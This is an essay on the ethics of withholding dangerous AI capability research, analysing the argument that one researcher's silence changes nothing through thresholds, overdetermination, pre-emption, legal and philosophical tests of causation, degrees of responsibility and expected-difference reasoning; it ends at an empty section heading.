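# Withholding dangerous AI research and whether one researcher's restraint changes the outcome

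## The argument that one researcher's silence makes no difference

Withholding a research result means keeping some or all of it from the public, temporarily or permanently, though it may still be shared with selected people. Biologists and computer security researchers have long had to decide when the danger of misuse justifies withholding a result. AI researchers took up the question in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2. A common objection is that withholding achieves nothing, because somebody else will publish the same thing.

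A hypothetical researcher has found a cheap way to make a freely downloadable AI model break into company networks. Her finding is a capability result, meaning a finding, method, dataset or model that lets people do something new with AI or do something they already could more cheaply. Most capability results are harmless or useful, but hers is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an information hazard, "information that may be harmful to share". Ten other groups may reach the same result, and some may have it already. She is inclined to keep quiet, but a colleague tells her not to bother because the method will be circulating within the year whatever she does.

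Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Yet they also endorse a point they credit to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her commentary, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), defends stress-testing cryptography as a way to strengthen it. If adversaries may well find the weaknesses anyway, the secrecy needs a justification. The companies answer that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and both are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

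### The forms that withholding takes

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) sort a researcher's options by content (what she releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Permanent silence is the extreme case, while a researcher who delays release changes only the timing.

Researchers can change what they release by redacting part of it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools can be released separately, and that each helps different people. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how marketers and manipulators can influence the answers of AI search engines, published its measurements but withheld its templates for generating manipulative content.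 *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that half of them withheld source code or prompts. Withholding was the only concrete countermeasure the review detected in those papers.

Restricted sharing changes who gets a result. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of offensive security research that trusted organisations might share among themselves to find vulnerabilities, but that would do harm if it spread further. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a tiered approach, sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios with trusted technical bodies. A researcher can also report privately to a government, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, or to the vendor of the vulnerable product, which is ordinary practice in computer security. If she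 publishes later, the period in which chosen defenders have the result before the public does is called a defender window.

The colleague's objection may work against one of these forms of restraint but not another. If ten groups are about to publish a method, permanent silence about it might be pointless, but a private report to the vendor this week could still get the security hole patched.

### What the threshold counts

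The colleague assumes that the harm depends on how far the capability has spread. The threshold of diffusion is the point where enough results are public, or enough actors hold the capability, for the harm to occur. These are two different counts, and one can rise without the other.

A threshold in the number of public results fits cases where attackers need several published pieces, or where each new paper opens another line of attack. A threshold in the number of actors fits cases where defenders can handle a few capable attackers but not a few hundred. One publication may add many actors or none. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps actors who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. If there are no such actors, the publication adds one public result and no dangerous actors.

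The number of capable actors can also rise when no one publishes anything new. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists other routes to a withheld model's capability, including independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries and a rival's release. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an "access effect", in which more actors can reproduce dangerous models as the computing power they need shrinks. A researcher who counts only papers may therefore think the threshold is further off than it is.

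Suppose it is known that ten other groups have results interchangeable with those of the researcher with the network attack, and that the harm follows once four of the eleven results are public. Each publication adds the same amount to the total, so any four are enough. For example, each group's method might work on a different family of models, so that each paper enables a new set of attackers, and defenders can cope with three such sets but not four. The harm happens without her if four or more of the other groups publish, and it doesn't happen even if she publishes when two or fewer of them do. Her publication is pivotal only when exactly three of the others publish, because it then brings the total to four.

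Real cases are messier. Nobody knows the number in advance, and there may be no sharp number to know.

### The argument in premises

The colleague's remark can now be put as an argument:

1. The harm occurs only if diffusion reaches the threshold.
2. Whether diffusion reaches the threshold does not depend on what this researcher does.
3. An act that changes no outcome cannot be wrong because of its outcome.
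4. So the researcher has no outcome-based reason to withhold.

Here, an act makes a difference if the outcome would have been different without it. Even if a researcher's silence makes no difference in this sense, she may still have other kinds of reasons to stay silent, such as a promise to her employer or an objection to being one of the people who armed the attackers.

Premise 1 is questionable because it treats the harm as all or nothing. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, warns against reasoning from "the problem will still exist, whatever I do" to "what I do makes no difference", since many problems come in degrees. Climate change will occur whatever one person does, but that person's actions could still affect how much the climate changes. If a third published attack already does some damage, and a fifth does more than a fourth, the researcher's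 paper may matter both below and above the threshold. The premises also ignore when the threshold is reached, though delaying the harm may reduce it. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), how well society can protect itself against a catastrophic capability depends on the time between laboratories disclosing it to governments and its spread to malicious actors.

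Premise 3 comes from act-consequentialism, the view that the moral status of an act depends entirely on the difference it makes to outcomes. Few people hold that view without reservation, but the premise has some appeal even to those who reject it. A philosophy blog post, *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), considers the case in which everyone else is certain to bring about the harm regardless, and argues that a lone person who holds back is deluded about "cooperating" with them. The fault lies with the others. That seems right for this case, but the argument is more troubling when all eleven groups are decent and accept it. Each group publishes on the same reasoning, that its own paper changes nothing, so the total passes four and the harm occurs. The post treats only this sort of case as worrying, where each person acts rightly according to the theory and together they do the damage.

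The conclusion matters in practice because a researcher who stays silent gives up both credit and scrutiny. Losing credit is a real sacrifice, since publication at a recognised venue is key to a career in the field, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) noted in a report on publication norms. Even published safety work gets little scrutiny. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny and one person coded it, but unpublished work is unlikely to get more scrutiny.

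Defenders may lose the most from withholding. Commey argues that well-funded attackers can often steal or buy a substitute for a withheld model, while defenders with little money go without. The strength of this argument depends on whether a defence exists. A vendor can often patch a software flaw within weeks, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI misuse is usually so easy to fix. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, where the "vulnerability" is that people recognise each other by voice. Even so, if premise 2 is true, publishing adds no harm, so even a modest benefit is enough to favour it.

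### Four grounds for the second premise

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and people who assert it can mean quite different things. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed that "If I don't do it, someone else will" is only one of several arguments from the insignificance of a single act, and he treated them separately. Later writers have sometimes conflated them. Venkatesh complains that some of the literature on climate ethics uses "overdetermination" for both tiny effects and replacement by others, and thinks this led the philosopher John Broome to dismiss arguments he had misread. For a researcher deciding whether to publish, four grounds for the premise are worth distinguishing, because different facts would refute them.

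**Her contribution is tiny.** The standard illustration is Derek Parfit's Drops of Water, which *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) retells. Ten thousand men lie in the desert in painful thirst, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will serve all the men equally. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel. Together, the pints end the suffering. A paper that makes a known attack slightly cheaper may be like one of those pints. It adds to public knowledge without noticeably changing what attackers can do.

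Several philosophers reply that at least one pint must do something, or the whole cartload would do nothing. Nefsky does not think this reply settles the matter. Either way, the researcher with the network attack cannot argue that her contribution makes no difference, because her result is a quarter of what the harm requires.

**There are more than enough others.** An outcome is overdetermined when there are more contributions than it needs, so that no single one is necessary. If four papers are enough and six of the ten groups have already posted theirs, the researcher's would be the seventh. The study of AI search defends publication partly on a similar ground, that would-be manipulators can already buy or observe the know-how. But the team held back its templates because releasing them would directly lower the barrier to misuse. It evidently thought that enough was already available from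 others for one part of the work but not for another, and a researcher can ask the same question about each part of her own paper.

Nefsky distinguishes closed cases, where the outcome is already settled, from open cases, where it still depends on what people go on to do. The case is closed if six papers containing the result have been posted, but it is still open if six groups merely have the result, since they may all decide to keep quiet. It is easy to assume that ten others will publish a result because they have it.

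**Someone would replace her.** In this case, called pre-emption, another group would publish the same thing with the same effect if she did not. Bernard Williams's example, which both Venkatesh and Nefsky discuss, is George, a chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that another chemist will take it if he refuses. His refusal would have no effect, even though his work would have a large one. Replacement differs from overdetermination, where six other papers are already out and her silence leaves six public results instead of seven. If she has a replacement, such as a rival group that would drop its own paper if she published first, her silence leaves the total unchanged.

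Rivals with the same tools can reach the same result. In *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, Hall reported in July 2026 on two research efforts that had used the same AI model in different ways to solve one problem. This shows that a substitute is possible but not that one is certain, and George's case is forceful because it stipulates certainty. Venkatesh allows that replacement is often partial. For example, cutting one's own carbon emissions by a tonne probably cuts the world's by less than a tonne. The same is true of a researcher whose rivals *might* step in, so premise 2 is only partly true of her.

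Shevlane and Dafoe count it in favour of publishing if attackers could discover the result for themselves, but they do not let a researcher count the claim that another research group will soon publish it. They say researchers should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is sensible advice for a field that can act together, but it does not make premise 2 false for a researcher whose field will not.

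**She is unlikely to be pivotal.** Suppose the case is open, her result counts in full and nobody would step in for her. It may still be improbable that exactly three of the ten others publish. But this supports only the claim that the outcome *probably* does not depend on her. Venkatesh compares her choice to pulling the trigger of a gun that has a bullet in one of several chambers. Most likely nothing happens, but act-consequentialism still condemns pulling the trigger because it judges an act by the expected difference it makes, which is the change in each possible case weighted by the probability of that case.

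A small chance of making a large difference is also distinct from a chance of making only a small one, a point the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) takes up. The researcher has the first kind of chance, since the fourth paper brings on the whole harm. Specific knowledge could still justify the colleague's claim. The same post discusses Mark Budolfson's argument that details about a system, such as the slack in a supply chain, can make a person confident that they are far from any threshold. If the researcher learns that eight of the ten groups have firmly decided to stay silent, she knows that her paper cannot be the fourth.

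## Whether a publication that was not needed is still a cause of the harm

Suppose the researcher and all ten other groups published their methods for breaking into company networks, and the attacks happened. Four of the eleven papers would have been enough, so the attacks would have happened without hers. Her paper may still have helped cause them, although the colleague's argument makes it easy to infer "I didn't cause it" from "it would have happened anyway".

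Lawyers and philosophers have long studied whether something can be a cause of a harm that would have happened without it, mostly using examples of fires and gunshots. Most of them would count a researcher's paper as a cause even if it was not needed for the harm. It is harder to say whether that gives her a reason to withhold it.

### Two shooters and a chemist

If two people shoot a man at the same moment, his death is overdetermined when both bullets hit him and either alone would have killed him. If Williams's chemist George accepts the weapons job, the case is instead one of pre-emption, because only George does the work and the chemist who would have taken the job in his place does none of it.

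Pre-emption can also come late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a fire that burns down a building shortly before a second fire, already on its way, would have done the same.

To tell which case she is in, the researcher has to ask whether her rivals' plans depend on hers. A rival who will publish whatever she does is like the second shooter, while one who would publish only if she stayed silent is like the chemist waiting to take George's job. The two shooters can save the man by agreeing not to fire, but an agreement to refuse George's job has to include everyone who might take it. A similar agreement among researchers would have to include groups that haven't yet started work.

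Venkatesh thinks pre-emption is a problem for act-consequentialists even if they win their argument about tiny contributions. They usually argue that one vote or one meal might make a difference, because other people may have brought the total to just below a threshold. Venkatesh grants this for the sake of argument but points out that it doesn't help with George. Whoever takes the job crosses the threshold, but someone is certain to take it whether or not George does, so his acceptance makes no expected difference.

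This assumes the rival chemist would certainly take the job, an assumption Venkatesh relaxes in a footnote. If the rival might refuse too, George's acceptance looks harmful in expectation. But the rival might pursue more dangerous research than George would, and George may need the salary more, which could offset the chance of the job going unfilled. Similarly, the researcher's silence could make matters worse if she would leave out the working code and whoever published in her place would include it.

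Venkatesh thinks pre-emption is widespread. In the clothing industry, for example, a manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose out to a harsher rival, and the same harm would go on. He doubts only that replacement is complete for carbon emissions. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, one household's cut frees permits that firms can buy, but some emissions need no permit, and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground. John Broome estimated the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at one dollar, and Venkatesh argues that the true figure is lower. A lower figure can still change the decision when restraint requires a large sacrifice. If the researcher puts the chance of a replacement at 70 per cent, she should expect her silence to prevent only 30 per cent of the harm it would prevent if no one replaced her, and weigh that against what she gives up by staying silent.

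Researchers rarely replace one another as automatically as participants in a permit market do. The closest case is a race for priority in which the loser drops the project. Even then, the loser may publish anyway, in which case the harm is overdetermined, meaning that either publication would have been enough to cause it.

### The but-for test

Courts usually start from the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is appealing because people care whether an act made a difference, and the test seems to isolate that. Premise 2 of the colleague's argument relies on the same comparison.

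The but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, fails when there are more causes than the harm needs. If two people shoot a man and either bullet alone would have killed him, he would have died without the first shot and also without the second, so by this test neither shooter caused his death. The result is even odder in the research case. Suppose the attacks require publications from four groups. If exactly four publish, each of them caused the attacks, but if a fifth also publishes, none of them did.

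Pre-emption defeats the test too, since the building would have burned down even without the first fire. Even when the test does give an answer, it can be hard to establish. The encyclopedia describes a case in which a sailor drowned after someone had destroyed a life preserver. To apply the test, a court would have to decide whether anyone would have thrown the preserver in time, and far enough. Similarly, the researcher would have to know what ten other groups would have done if she had not published.

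Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, report that the legal scholar Friedrich Toepel accepts the odd result and insists that none of the duplicate conditions is a cause. The philosopher David Lewis, who built an influential theory of causation on counterfactuals, set such cases aside because he thought people had no firm opinions about them. Courts do seem to have firm opinions, since they hold both culpable parties liable when either one's act was enough by itself. They also impose liability when there are three factors and any two would have been enough, which is closer to the researcher's situation.

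Others have tried to repair the test, for example by describing the harm in more detail and asking whether the building would have burned down at that time and in that way. The attacks that followed eleven papers presumably differed somehow from those that would have followed ten. Wright and Puppe object that with enough detail anything becomes a cause. If the description of the injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes a cause. Some details matter, such as how early the attacks came, but each needs its own justification.

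Another repair treats the eleven papers as a single cause, since removing all of them would have prevented the attacks. The philosopher John Mackie accepted such a group as a cause but denied that any individual member was one. Wright and Puppe call that illogical. It also still allows the researcher to claim that her own paper was not a cause.

### Counting a paper that was not needed

In 1959 the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker sense of "necessary". Richard Wright developed it in 1985 as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if some set of conditions that actually held was enough for the harm, and would not have been enough without it. There may be other sufficient sets that do not include it. Applied to the researcher, the test goes as follows:

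1. List the conditions that actually held. Eleven papers were public, attackers were able to use them, and the networks were unpatched.
2. Choose a set from the list that includes her paper and was enough for the harm. Her paper and any three others will do, together with the attackers and the unpatched networks.
3. Take her paper out of the set. Three papers remain, which is too few.
4. Her paper was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause.

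The same reasoning applies to each of the other ten. Wright and Puppe give a smaller version in which three people vote for a measure that needs two votes. Each vote is a cause because it forms a sufficient set with one of the others. Critics object that this means pretending the third vote never happened. Wright and Puppe reply that it did happen, but the set doesn't have to include it.

The steps above assume that all eleven papers were out before the attacks began. If the attacks began as soon as the fourth appeared, the other seven, like the second fire, caused none of the damage done before they came out. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland make a similar point in their book on global poverty, which *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) examines. In their story, fifty-one people shovel garden waste into a lake until the water floods an island and drowns its resident,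 Robinson. If forty loads are enough and people come one at a time, the first forty drown him and the last eleven contribute nothing. If they all tip their waste in together, each probably contributes. A researcher who publishes late therefore has a better defence than one who publishes early, though her paper may still add to later attacks.

The weak point of the NESS test is the word "sufficient". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the poison and the drinking already guarantee that she dies, whether from the poison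 or something else. He also asks where the extra conditions would end, since the set might then have to include that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. The list of conditions for four papers on network attacks has no obvious end either.

The account Halpern developed with Judea Pearl deals with this by first requiring a model, with variables for the facts that could have been different and equations for how those variables depend on one another. The researcher's model could have a variable for each of the eleven groups, equal to 1 if the group publishes and 0 if it doesn't. A twelfth variable would represent the attacks, which occur if at least four groups publish.

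The account then applies the but-for test to a hypothetical case in which seven of the ten other groups stayed silent. Only three papers would have been public without hers, so the attacks would have depended on her paper. Her paper is therefore a cause of the actual attacks, even though they would have happened without it.

There have to be limits on which variations one may imagine, or pre-empted acts would count as causes too. Halpern illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's throw would have mattered if Suzy hadn't thrown, but he did not break the bottle. The solution is to include in the model whether each rock hit. For Billy's throw to be a cause, the bottle would have to break in the variation without Suzy's throw even if his rock still never hit it, and it wouldn't. If the model included only who threw,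 nothing in it would distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

The verdict thus depends on the model. Halpern regards this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model fits the facts. The choice of model matters most when contributions are unequal. Suppose another laboratory releases a finished attack tool that is equivalent to four papers, and the researcher adds her single paper. If the laboratory could only have released the whole tool or nothing, her paper is not a cause, because the tool is enough for the attacks without her paper, and her paper would not be enough without the tool. But if the laboratory could have released a partial version equivalent to three papers, her paper counts as a cause, because it would have supplied the fourth paper needed for the attacks.

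Halpern describes two factories that discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent when 14 are enough for injury. Whether the smaller discharge is a cause depends on whether the larger polluter could adjust the amount or could only discharge all of it or none. In cases of this kind, Wright would count the smaller contribution as a cause, but Puppe would not if the larger one was sufficient by itself. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that developers can release code, data and tools separately, which suggests that the model with an adjustable amount will often be the right one for AI research.

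### Degrees of responsibility

Publishing one of eleven papers when four would be enough to cause the harm seems different from publishing one of exactly four, but on both accounts the researcher is a cause in either case. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish the two cases by degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(*k* + 1) for a cause, where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it, and 0 for anything that is not a cause.

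Chockler and Halpern illustrate degree of responsibility with an election won by eleven votes to none. Five of the other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any one vote was decisive. The number of changes needed, *k*, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 1/6. In an election that ended 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive without any changes, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

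In the researcher's case, ten other groups published. Her paper would be critical if exactly three of them had published, so seven would have had to stay silent. That makes *k* equal to 7 and her degree of responsibility 1/8, as it is for each of the other groups. The eight is the size of the smallest group, including her, that could have prevented the attacks by keeping quiet together.

| Papers public | Would her silence alone have prevented the attacks? | Degree of responsibility | Equal share of the harm |
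|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | No | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 7 | No | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| 11 | No | 1/8 | 1/11 |

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, so 1/8 does not mean an eighth of the damage. Eleven groups with 1/8 each add up to more than one, and four groups with a degree of 1 add up to four. The exact number also deserves little weight. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions an alternative, 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, that would give the researcher 1/128. He cites some experimental evidence that people assign responsibility roughly as the original formula does, but later experiments suggest that they also consider how many ways there are to make an act critical.

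In cases of pre-emption, a person's degree of responsibility can be high even though their act didn't change the outcome. Suzy's degree is 1 if the model allows a variation in which she doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses. It is 1/2 if the model allows only variations in which Billy doesn't throw. By the same reasoning, George's degree would be 1 or 1/2, even though his refusal wouldn't have stopped anything.

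These figures all assume that the facts are known. For someone who is still deciding, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person believes. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one of them has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the researcher thinks it equally likely that three, six or ten of the other groups will publish, her degree of responsibility would be 1, 1/4 or 1/8, and her degree of blame is the average, 11/24, or a little under a half. This is higher than her one-in-three chance of being pivotal because she also has some responsibility in the two cases in which the attacks would have happened without her.

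Halpern adds that what a person ought to have believed may matter more than what she did believe. His example is a doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, although the danger was documented in the literature. A researcher who never asked whether other groups were about to publish might be faulted for the same reason.

### Interchangeable and complementary results

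So far we have assumed that any four of the eleven papers would be enough. Capability results can also be complementary, with each supplying something the others lack. In Halpern's example, a forest fire has two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. If either is enough to start the fire, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

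Suppose an attack needs three pieces: a way to find flaws in a network, a way to turn a flaw into a working break-in, and a way to avoid detection. Three groups publish one piece each. Each group can truthfully say that its piece is harmless by itself. But if no piece has a substitute, withholding any one of them blocks the attack. Each publication therefore passes the but-for test, and premise 2 is false for all three groups. "My part does nothing alone" is a much worse excuse than "it would have happened without me", because it can be true even when a researcher could have prevented the whole harm by withholding her part.

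Many cases will be mixed. If an attack needs both a way to find flaws and a way to avoid detection, and three groups publish interchangeable versions of the first while only a fourth group publishes the second, each of the three has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The fourth has a degree of 1, because it could have stopped the attack alone. It would be wrong to tell the fourth group that three others were working on the same problem, since none of them had a way to avoid detection.

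So we learn little from the number of rival groups in a field until we know which piece each one has. The colleague's argument holds only if all ten groups have the same piece. If they have ten different pieces, all of them necessary, any one group could prevent the harm by withholding its own. This works only until someone finds another way to supply the missing piece, so even a researcher in that position may only delay the harm.

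### From being a cause to having a reason

Even if the researcher's paper, one of the eleven interchangeable ones, was a cause of the attacks, that may not have been a reason against publishing it. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers a "bookkeeping" proposal that assigns each of *n* acts 1/*n* of the harm they do together. The proposal is attractive because, if the total harm outweighs the total benefit, each act's share of the harm also outweighs its share of the benefit, so a consequentialist can condemn every act. Kagan rejects it because we learn "nothing about whether or not my act actually makes a difference" from its share of the total.

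The table supports his view. With four papers public, the researcher's silence would have prevented all of the harm, but her share is only a quarter. With eleven public, her silence would have prevented none of it, but her share is still 1/11. Dividing the harm this way can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose that, with eleven papers public, attacks cost companies $110 million, and her paper helps some companies avoid a further $1 million in losses. Her share of the harm is $10 million, which is more than the $1 million her paper saves, so by this method she should withhold it. If she does, the attackers still cause $110 million of damage, and the companies lose the extra $1 million.

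Degrees of responsibility are no better a guide to what an act changes, and Chockler and Halpern don't claim otherwise. They say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for a moral judgement. Kagan goes further, saying that a consequentialist, strictly speaking, doesn't care which events an act causes, only how the history of the world would have gone if the person had acted differently. If he is right, showing that her paper was a cause doesn't help rebut premise 2.

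The law also separates causing a harm from being liable for it. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit, which can excuse someone who caused an injury that would almost certainly have happened anyway. It applies when nobody was responsible for the alternative source of the injury, so the researcher could not invoke it if the other ten groups were also at fault. The attackers' role might give her a better defense. Under Anglo-American law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, a later person who deliberately brings about the harm can break the chain of responsibility from an earlier act. But Wright and Puppe describe this limit as covering highly unexpected interventions, and it would not be highly unexpected for criminals to use a published method of attack.

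People who think that causal responsibility matters in itself can answer Kagan with Barry and Øverland's argument that a person has a reason not to risk becoming part of the set of conditions that actually brings about a harm. The reason's strength depends on how likely she is to end up in the set and how bad the harm is. Unlike Kagan's approach, this argument can apply to someone who knows that her restraint would prevent nothing. It also fits the intuitions that Tom, one of the people shovelling waste into the lake, does something wrong, and that it would be permissible to use force against the whole crowd to save Robinson.

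*Individual contributions to collective harm* raises three objections to the proposal. First, it gives no reason against acting to people who know they will be too late to join the set, though their conduct may still seem wrong. Second, the benefits of acting may too easily outweigh the reason it does give. Third, being part of a group that causes harm is not the same as causing harm oneself, since Robinson would have drowned whatever Tom did.

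The third objection is less convincing than it looks. It depends on the view that harming someone means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, which implies that neither of the two shooters harmed the man they shot. Another argument in the paper is that one person's contribution to a problem like climate change may be too small to matter morally. That is plausible for a drive in the desert but not for the researcher, who supplied a quarter of what the attacks required.

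The second objection is harder to answer. If publishing would protect some companies and withholding would protect none, a researcher who acts on Barry and Øverland's reason leaves those companies exposed so that she isn't among the people who armed the attackers. Most people would accept a loss like that to avoid being one of the two shooters. It is less clear that they should accept it to avoid publishing a paper that also helps defenders. Barry and Øverland's reason doesn't depend on a better outcome, so it belongs with complicity and the other grounds for restraint that the colleague's argument doesn't affect.

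Causal responsibility has a clearer use after the harm is done. On one view, tort law exists to provide corrective justice, which requires those who culpably cause harm to compensate the victims. If the but-for test were the only test, each of the eleven groups could argue that the attacks would have happened without its paper, and the victims might recover nothing. Under the NESS test, that defense fails. The test could also deter publication, because groups that expect to pay damages have a reason to hold back even if each believes that its own paper changes nothing. If it deterred eight of the eleven, only three papers would come out, and the attacks would not happen.

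## The chance that one publication tips the threshold

Before anyone has published, the researcher cannot tell whether the attacks will depend on her paper. They will only if exactly three of the ten other groups publish, because hers would then be the fourth paper. If Kagan is right that a consequentialist cares only about how the outcome would have differed, the strength of her reason to withhold is the chance of that happening multiplied by the damage the attacks would do. Even a small chance might be enough, since the damage would be large. Philosophers have developed this reply mostly through examples about buying chicken.

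### One purchase in twenty-five

Peter Singer argued in 1980 that giving up factory-farmed chicken can matter even if the industry does not respond to one lost customer, because there must be some number of lost customers to which it does respond. He said a utilitarian should value a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens the same as the certainty of saving ten. Alastair Norcross made a similar argument in 2004. If each American who eats chicken eats 25 birds a year, and the industry breeds 250,000 fewer only when 10,000 people give up chicken, then one person who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that cut. She can therefore expect to save 25 birds, the number she would have eaten.

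Kagan takes the reasoning more slowly:

1. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25.
2. Twenty-four out of every 25 purchases change nothing, and one leads the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds.
3. A customer who doesn't know the day's count has a 1 in 25 chance of making that purchase.
4. The expected harm of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering.
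5. The customer doesn't need to know that the number is 25. If every *T*th purchase triggers an order for *T* chickens, the expected harm is 1/*T* × *T*, which is still one chicken.

Kagan corrects the third step. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates. The fiftieth customer triggered the second order, but if she had walked past, the next customer would have triggered it instead. Nobody's purchase made a difference, because 66 sales also lead to two crates. If exactly 50 people buy, every purchase made a difference, because 49 sales lead to only one crate. Whether a purchase makes a difference therefore depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. Without special information, the total is as likely to be a multiple of 25 as to leave any other remainder, so the chance that a purchase makes a difference is still 1 in 25.

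The same correction applies to papers. If all eleven groups are going to publish, the group that publishes fourth is not pivotal, because the fifth paper would lead to the attacks anyway, though perhaps later.

Kagan accepts that the result depends on what the customer knows. He imagines a customer with proof that the butcher orders chickens in multiples of 25 and that 66 other people will buy one today. Her purchase would be the 67th, which would not trigger another order, so its expected harm is zero. A researcher who knew that eight other groups were certain to publish would be in the same position.

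Research also lacks the link between threshold and harm that makes *T* cancel. A butcher orders about as many chickens as he has sold, so when it takes more sales to trigger an order, the order is larger. In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham (2020) imagine two restaurants where this link is missing. One tortures a puppy to flavour every ten chocolate mousses, and the other tortures one for every 100,000. The harm is the same, but a customer of the second restaurant has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it, which they estimate is about the chance that an average American driver will kill someone in the next month. They conclude that the threshold argument cannot give one general verdict. Similarly, a threshold of forty papers would not necessarily bring ten times the damage of a threshold of four, so the researcher has to estimate the chance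 and the damage separately.

### Knowing how far away the threshold is

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know too much about their situation for Kagan's reasoning to apply. His example is Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, so the 18,001st sale would trigger 5,000 extra shirts.

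By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering those shirts, so the expected effect of buying one is one extra shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's business knows that sales have never come within 2,000 of the trigger. Given that record, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people will buy a shirt this month is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero.

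Richard's surplus is a buffer, slack that absorbs small changes. Budolfson thinks the meat trade has buffers too, such as supermarket meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food. Buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. He compares them to a solid lead in an election, which makes any one voter's chance of deciding the result almost infinitesimal. In his view, the distance between the expected total and the threshold generally matters much more than the number of people involved. For network attacks, the buffer is defenders' spare capacity. If security teams could cope with nine published methods, and only two or three groups ever published, that capacity would absorb one more paper, just as Richard's surplus absorbs the purchase of one more T-shirt.

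Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move thresholds without removing them. A shopper could know she was far from a threshold only if she knew in detail how the buffers work and how many other people will buy. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds in the world's chicken supply. He also thinks Budolfson considers too short a period. Ranchers may raise the same number of cattle next year whatever one shopper does, but lower profits could eventually lead some of them to invest in something else.

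Hedden accepts that evidence usually lowers the expected effect of an act. When thresholds are far apart, most people are nowhere near one, so most who learned all the facts would find that their act made no difference. A few would find that they were right at a threshold. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* adds that buffers are reassuring only if other people's behaviour is highly predictable. Someone thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons should be unsure how many others are thinking the same. A researcher worried about publishing has similar grounds for doubt about the other ten groups.

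Hedden mentions that Richard could plan his printing so that sales never come near the trigger. This would help Budolfson, because a customer could then be confident of the gap without knowing either figure. Hedden sees little sign of such planning in farming, where many producers act independently. It is more plausible in security, since a vendor that expects ten papers on its product may hire enough people to handle ten. But vendors can plan only for methods they expect, and the researcher's method is new.

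Budolfson is right that logic alone can't determine the chance of being pivotal, and Hedden is probably right that shoppers know too little to put it near zero. A researcher may be better able to estimate it than a shopper, because she has only ten other groups to consider and may have met most of them.

### One of eleven groups

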